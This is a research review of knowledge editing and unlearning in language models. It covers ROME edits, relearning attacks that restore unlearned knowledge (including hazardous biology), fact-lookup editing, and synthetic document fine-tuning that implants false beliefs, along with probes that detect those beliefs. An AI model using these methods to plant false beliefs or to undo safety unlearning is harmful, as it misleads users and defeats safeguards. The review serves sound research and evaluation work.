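Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, tested whether a model can retrieve a fact through several paths. They used prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" and let the states at her name pass through only some of the layers. The skipped layers received states from the same prompt about Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German" instead of "English", it could answer without the skipped layers. They ran one search for a path from which no layer could be dropped, and another, which could end at a later layer, for an alternative path.

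The experiment covered 2,000 CounterFact facts for each of two models. The second search found a different path for 80.1% of the facts in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 82.7% in Qwen3 8B. In LLaMA, the main path ended at layer 4.6 on average and the alternative at layer 13.9.

This supports the idea that models can recall a fact in several ways, but Hochman and colleagues say it is unclear whether a model uses the alternative paths in a normal run. They also did not edit any facts. Two paths can share layers, so an edit to a shared layer could affect both.

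*Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) gives another reason to expect that a model can recall the old fact without using the edited weights. It finds that Qwen-based models recall facts mainly through early attention layers, whose weights ROME doesn't change. ROME edits to Qwen2.5-7B nonetheless succeed on the usual tests, so having another path to the old answer doesn't mean that the model will give it.

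ROME changes only one matrix, along one direction, but the edit can still counteract layers it leaves alone, because the matrix's new output can include a signal against "Seattle" as well as one for "Paris". *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) cites earlier work suggesting that ROME may only introduce a "loud" fact.

The claim that other paths keep the old fact is true in the sense that a ROME edit leaves their weights unchanged. Holmov and colleagues trained a mask that reversed most ROME edits not used in its training, which suggests that what remains in the model is often enough to recover the old answer.

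An edit can succeed and still be incomplete. Suppose two layers each add 1 to the logit for Seattle, and an edit makes one of them add 3 to Paris and −2 to Seattle instead. The model now answers "Paris", because the totals are 3 for Paris and −1 for Seattle. If someone removes the edited layer's output, Paris falls to 0, Seattle rises to 1, and the old answer returns. A rank-one change to the other layer could remove the remaining copy of the old fact. The first edit is incomplete because it changes too few matrices, and a higher-rank change to the same matrix would not help.

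### What follows for one edit, and for editing in general

The argument that a single ROME edit is incomplete is strongest when the goal is to remove the old fact. Anyone with the weights can bypass the edited matrix, and the model will give the old answer again if the rest of it is enough to produce that answer.

The argument also applies to some kinds of propagation, such as reverse questions, which never produce the edited subject's key.

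The argument implies less about robustness. Its three premises allow the signal for Paris to outweigh the signal for Seattle in every context, but ROME's formula guarantees the full change for only one key.

Undetectability depends mainly on whether the investigator has the original weights, since subtracting them exposes a rank-one change.

*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) claims a limit on every editing method. Superposition makes the keys of different features overlap, typically by around 1/√d for vectors with d dimensions. For GPT-2 XL, with 1,600 dimensions, that is 0.025. The paper argues that these overlaps add up until edits can no longer be both perfectly local and perfectly general. The number of edits at which this happens grows with √d, so a model with four times as many dimensions could take twice as many edits.

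The result depends on the superposition hypothesis and concerns many edits to one model, so it does not rule out a single complete edit. Most users also would not demand perfect locality, since a tiny shift in the output seldom changes an answer.

### The reference case: retraining from scratch

Complete editing seems possible in principle. If the model were trained again from the start on text that consistently places the Space Needle in Paris, subtracting the original weights from the new ones would give a weight change that turns the original model into the retrained one. If the retrained model counts as completely edited, that change is a complete edit, although it would alter nearly every weight. The difficulty is finding such a change without retraining.

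Research on unlearning, which aims to remove knowledge from a trained model, uses a similar reference case, a model trained without the fact. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) trace one formal version to Ginart and colleagues (2019). Because training involves chance, two runs can't be expected to give identical weights, so the unlearned model has to be compared with the range of models that retraining could have produced.

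This reference also keeps the four standards realistic, because an edited model only has to do as well as the retrained one. The retrained model would make mistakes too, and someone might argue it out of a true belief.

Researchers can rarely build the reference model. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, call it impractical to filter the training data and retrain because the datasets are so large. Researchers would also have to find every text that reveals the Space Needle's city, including travel directions and photo captions that only imply it. To train a model that places the tower in Paris, they would have to rewrite those texts as well, and the edit doesn't determine what the new versions should say.

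The usual substitute is to fine-tune one model on a set of invented facts, and a second model on the same set without the facts that the first will have to forget. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) does this with TOFU, a benchmark of fictitious facts. The second model is a control. If an attacker trains both models on the forgotten facts and they reach the same score, the attack may have taught the facts afresh without recovering anything.

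The paper also shows that a weak attack can easily make unlearning look successful. Some models seemed robust when the attacker trained them only on facts they were meant to keep, but most of the forgotten content came back when the attacker also trained them on forgotten facts. When the attack used SGD, a basic training algorithm, it recovered nothing from any model.

### Testing removal by relearning

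Deeb and Roger designed a test that needs no retrained model. They begin with a strict definition of removal. Let Y be the answer to a question, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. Let θ be the weights after training and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. The method has removed the answer if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is the mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. In other words, if the true answer had been 1949, the final weights would not be predictably different. The definition only makes sense for answers that nobody could guess from other knowledge.

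A ROME edit almost certainly fails this definition. It changes one matrix and leaves the others as they were after training. If any of those other weights depend on the old answer, the edited model does too. Training normally adjusts all the layers together, so it would be surprising if only one matrix carried any information about Seattle. The information left in the other matrices could still be too faint for anyone to use, which is why a practical test matters.

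The test randomly splits the facts meant to be removed from a model into two groups, T and V. An attacker retrains the model on T and then asks it about V. The facts are chosen so that knowing those in T doesn't help in guessing those in V. If the model's answers about V improve anyway, it must still have contained the information.

Deeb and Roger mainly used Llama-3-8B, with 628 facts in T and 157 in V. They tested three methods: gradient difference, which trains the model away from the facts; RMU, which disrupts the model's internal states on the topic; and training on incorrect answers, which is the closest of the three to editing. They measured

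recovery rate = accuracy on V of the unlearned model / accuracy on V of the original model

with both models retrained on T first. For facts learned in the original training, such as the years of historical events, every method had a recovery rate of at least 88%. On those events, the answers came back even when RMU was strong enough to cut accuracy on other knowledge to 25%.

The recovery rate doesn't correct for guessing, which gives 25% accuracy on four-option questions. If the original model scored 60% and the unlearned one 53%, the recovery rate would be 88%. Counting only accuracy above chance, it would be 80%, which is still most of the original knowledge.

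The results differed for random birthdays of invented people, which the researchers had first taught the model by fine-tuning. The recovery rate was below 35% for gradient difference and for training on incorrect answers, but stayed high for RMU. Guessing alone would give about 25% if the original model knew nearly all the birthdays, so the first two methods may have removed most of this information. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning changes a model only superficially and is easier to undo. If so, benchmarks of invented facts such as TOFU make removal look easier than it is.

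Deeb and Roger also built a model that was certain to retain hidden information after unlearning. They taught it birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, until it got 98% right, and then applied unlearning only to the second half. Accuracy on the birthdays it was meant to forget fell to 35%, and retraining on T brought it back to 83%. A ROME edit also leaves most layers untouched, but nobody appears to have run this test on a set of ROME edits. Passing it would not prove that the information had been removed, because Deeb and Roger expect the attack to fail if a model stores each hidden fact in a different place.

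*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) reports some progress against the same attack with a new method called MCU. It finds that models trained with MCU recover less than other models that had almost the same accuracy before the attack.

*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) reports a larger effect in Zephyr-7B-beta. An existing unlearning method had reduced the model's accuracy on a test of hazardous biology to 26%, about the same as guessing, but three rounds of relearning raised it to 51%. With the paper's addition to the method, accuracy was still 26% after the same relearning. Relearning with 60 samples raised accuracy to 63% without the addition and 36% with it.

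A model can resist a fine-tuning attack because the information is gone or because fine-tuning has become harder. Deeb and Roger tested an earlier method designed to make fine-tuning harder and recovered the knowledge after trying many learning rates. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) finds that none of the well-known unlearning methods it tested prevented relearning when the attacker tried enough learning rates.

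### Editing the layers that look facts up

Guo and colleagues asked whether an edit lasts better if it changes the layers where a fact first enters the model's internal states. They call these the fact-lookup layers, as distinct from the parts that later turn the fact into an answer. They tested this by editing Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B.

The main experiments used athletes and their sports. The researchers trained probes to read an athlete's sport from the model's internal states and chose the MLP layers where the probes' accuracy rose quickly. They then fine-tuned only those layers to give a new sport, with extra training terms to protect other facts and ordinary text. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same number of weights in parts chosen by causal tracing and, separately, the whole model.

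All the edits were trained on sentence completion, so the researchers also tested the same facts with multiple-choice questions. When they edited randomly chosen athletes, only the fact-lookup edits carried over meaningfully to this format. Their accuracy on the new answer exceeded that of the other approaches by more than 40%.

The probes gave similar results. After edits guided by causal tracing, the early layers still represented the original sport for almost every edited athlete. This was much less true after fact-lookup edits.

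Guo and colleagues then retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the edited athletes and tested them on the other half. The models recovered up to 63% of the forgotten information after edits guided by causal tracing, but only about 20% after fact-lookup edits.

These results qualify the earlier finding that locating a fact doesn't help with editing it. Hase and colleagues measured whether the model gave the new answer, and it did after edits to almost any layer. The choice of layers may matter more for whether the edit survives a change of format or an attack.

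The evidence for removal is still narrow, because it comes from sets of 16 or 64 athletes who play one of three sports. Relearning recovered none of the facts from CounterFact, whichever layers the researchers had edited, so that test couldn't show an advantage for any choice of layers. The researchers also fine-tuned several layers, so the results don't show that a rank-one edit to a single fact-lookup layer would last as well.

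### Editing and unlearning compared

*KnowledgeSmith* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared AlphaEdit with an unlearning method called ReLearn on 13 models with 1 to 123 billion parameters, a far wider range than in most editing research. Both methods had to replace a fact with a new one, using 1 to 10,000 training examples. The facts formed hierarchies in biology, economics, history and physics, from broad concepts to specific details such as the year of a discovery.

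They report that editing tended to change related facts that should have stayed the same, while unlearning often failed to spread as far as it should have. They also asked each question in reverse. More training examples at first improved the answers to direct questions, but the answers to reverse questions still reflected the old knowledge.

When the models answered in their own words, the old knowledge remained in 20% of cases after editing and 35% after unlearning. Unwanted changes to related facts appeared in 35% of cases after editing and 15% after unlearning, and contradictions in 30% and 12%. So neither method both removed the old knowledge and carried the change through to related facts.

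Many of the reported accuracies on four-option questions are close to the 25% expected from guessing, and some are lower. The LLaMA models scored roughly 16% to 23% after unlearning. Differences between methods at these accuracies may mean little. The paper also contradicts itself about where editing spreads too far, naming the higher levels of the hierarchy in one place and the lower levels in another.

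### Training on synthetic documents

Synthetic document fine-tuning gives a model many different texts in which the new fact is true. Slocum and colleagues used it in three steps:

1. They wrote a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the fact holds, including supporting details and some of its consequences.
2. A language model turned this into about 40,000 documents, such as news articles, academic papers and textbook passages.
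3. They trained the target model on these documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages, using LoRA.

The description deals with part of the problem of undefined consequences, because its author decides what else would be true. The method costs much more than a ROME edit. The documents for one fact contain about 20 million tokens and cost roughly $80 to generate with the model the researchers mostly used.

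They implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B, a much larger model than most editing experiments use. The facts ranged from plausible events to obvious falsehoods, such as gravity following an inverse cube law. For comparison, they wrote the fact into the prompt or edited the model with AlphaEdit. They did not include ROME.

The researchers tested propagation with tasks that depended on the fact without stating it. A model that had learned the false baking temperature might have to write code for a smart oven or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Prompting and synthetic documents both led models to use the false fact in such tasks, except when it was obviously false, but AlphaEdit mostly did not. Training on varied documents worked much better on these tasks than training on paraphrases of the description, although the two did about equally well on direct questions about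 the fact.

To test robustness, they told the models that their training had included something false, asked them to criticize a text containing the false fact, and had another model argue against the fact for four turns. The models mostly kept beliefs from synthetic documents but often abandoned those from prompts and AlphaEdit. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trains models to absorb facts from the prompt more fully. This works better than plain prompting, but under repeated challenge the models still abandon the resulting beliefs more easily than those from synthetic documents.

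The comparison puts AlphaEdit at a disadvantage because the method is designed for a short subject and object. Slocum and colleagues had to break each description into single sentences, and some of the resulting subjects and objects were long phrases. Giving AlphaEdit more rewrites of each sentence did not consistently improve its results. The results show that AlphaEdit handles detailed stories badly, but they are weaker evidence about simple facts, such as which city a tower is in.

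Low rank alone was not a barrier. Slocum and colleagues usually trained LoRA updates of rank 64. Rank-one updates did much worse after one pass through the documents but implanted strong beliefs after ten. LoRA normally changes many matrices, so this result is not evidence that a rank-one change to a single matrix could do the same. The result is consistent with the two-layer example, in which the number of matrices was the obstacle.

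The study did not test removal because attackers who try to extract the old answer were outside its scope. The baking example suggests that the old answer often survives. The model trained on the false law of gravity also used that law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it.

Tests of whether implanted facts can be detected gave mixed results. Ordinary truth probes, trained on well-known true and false statements, usually classified the implanted claims as true and the original facts as false. In a harder test on Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers implanted 20 true and 20 false facts and trained probes specifically to tell true statements from false ones. These probes identified most of the implanted falsehoods, but missed all those about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five about plausible earlier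 events. Identifying a falsehood this way doesn't show that the model disbelieves it, because the probes may have responded to features of the synthetic text, such as its many words for surprise.

The models' behaviour could also reveal the training. One model had learned a false story about the approval of Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS. In early versions of the method, it brought up the drug when asked about choosing a career in healthcare policy. The ordinary web pages reduced such mentions. So did a special tag at the start of each synthetic document, which taught the model to raise the subject mainly when the tag was present. Even with both measures, the trained models mentioned the implanted subjects somewhat more often than the original model.
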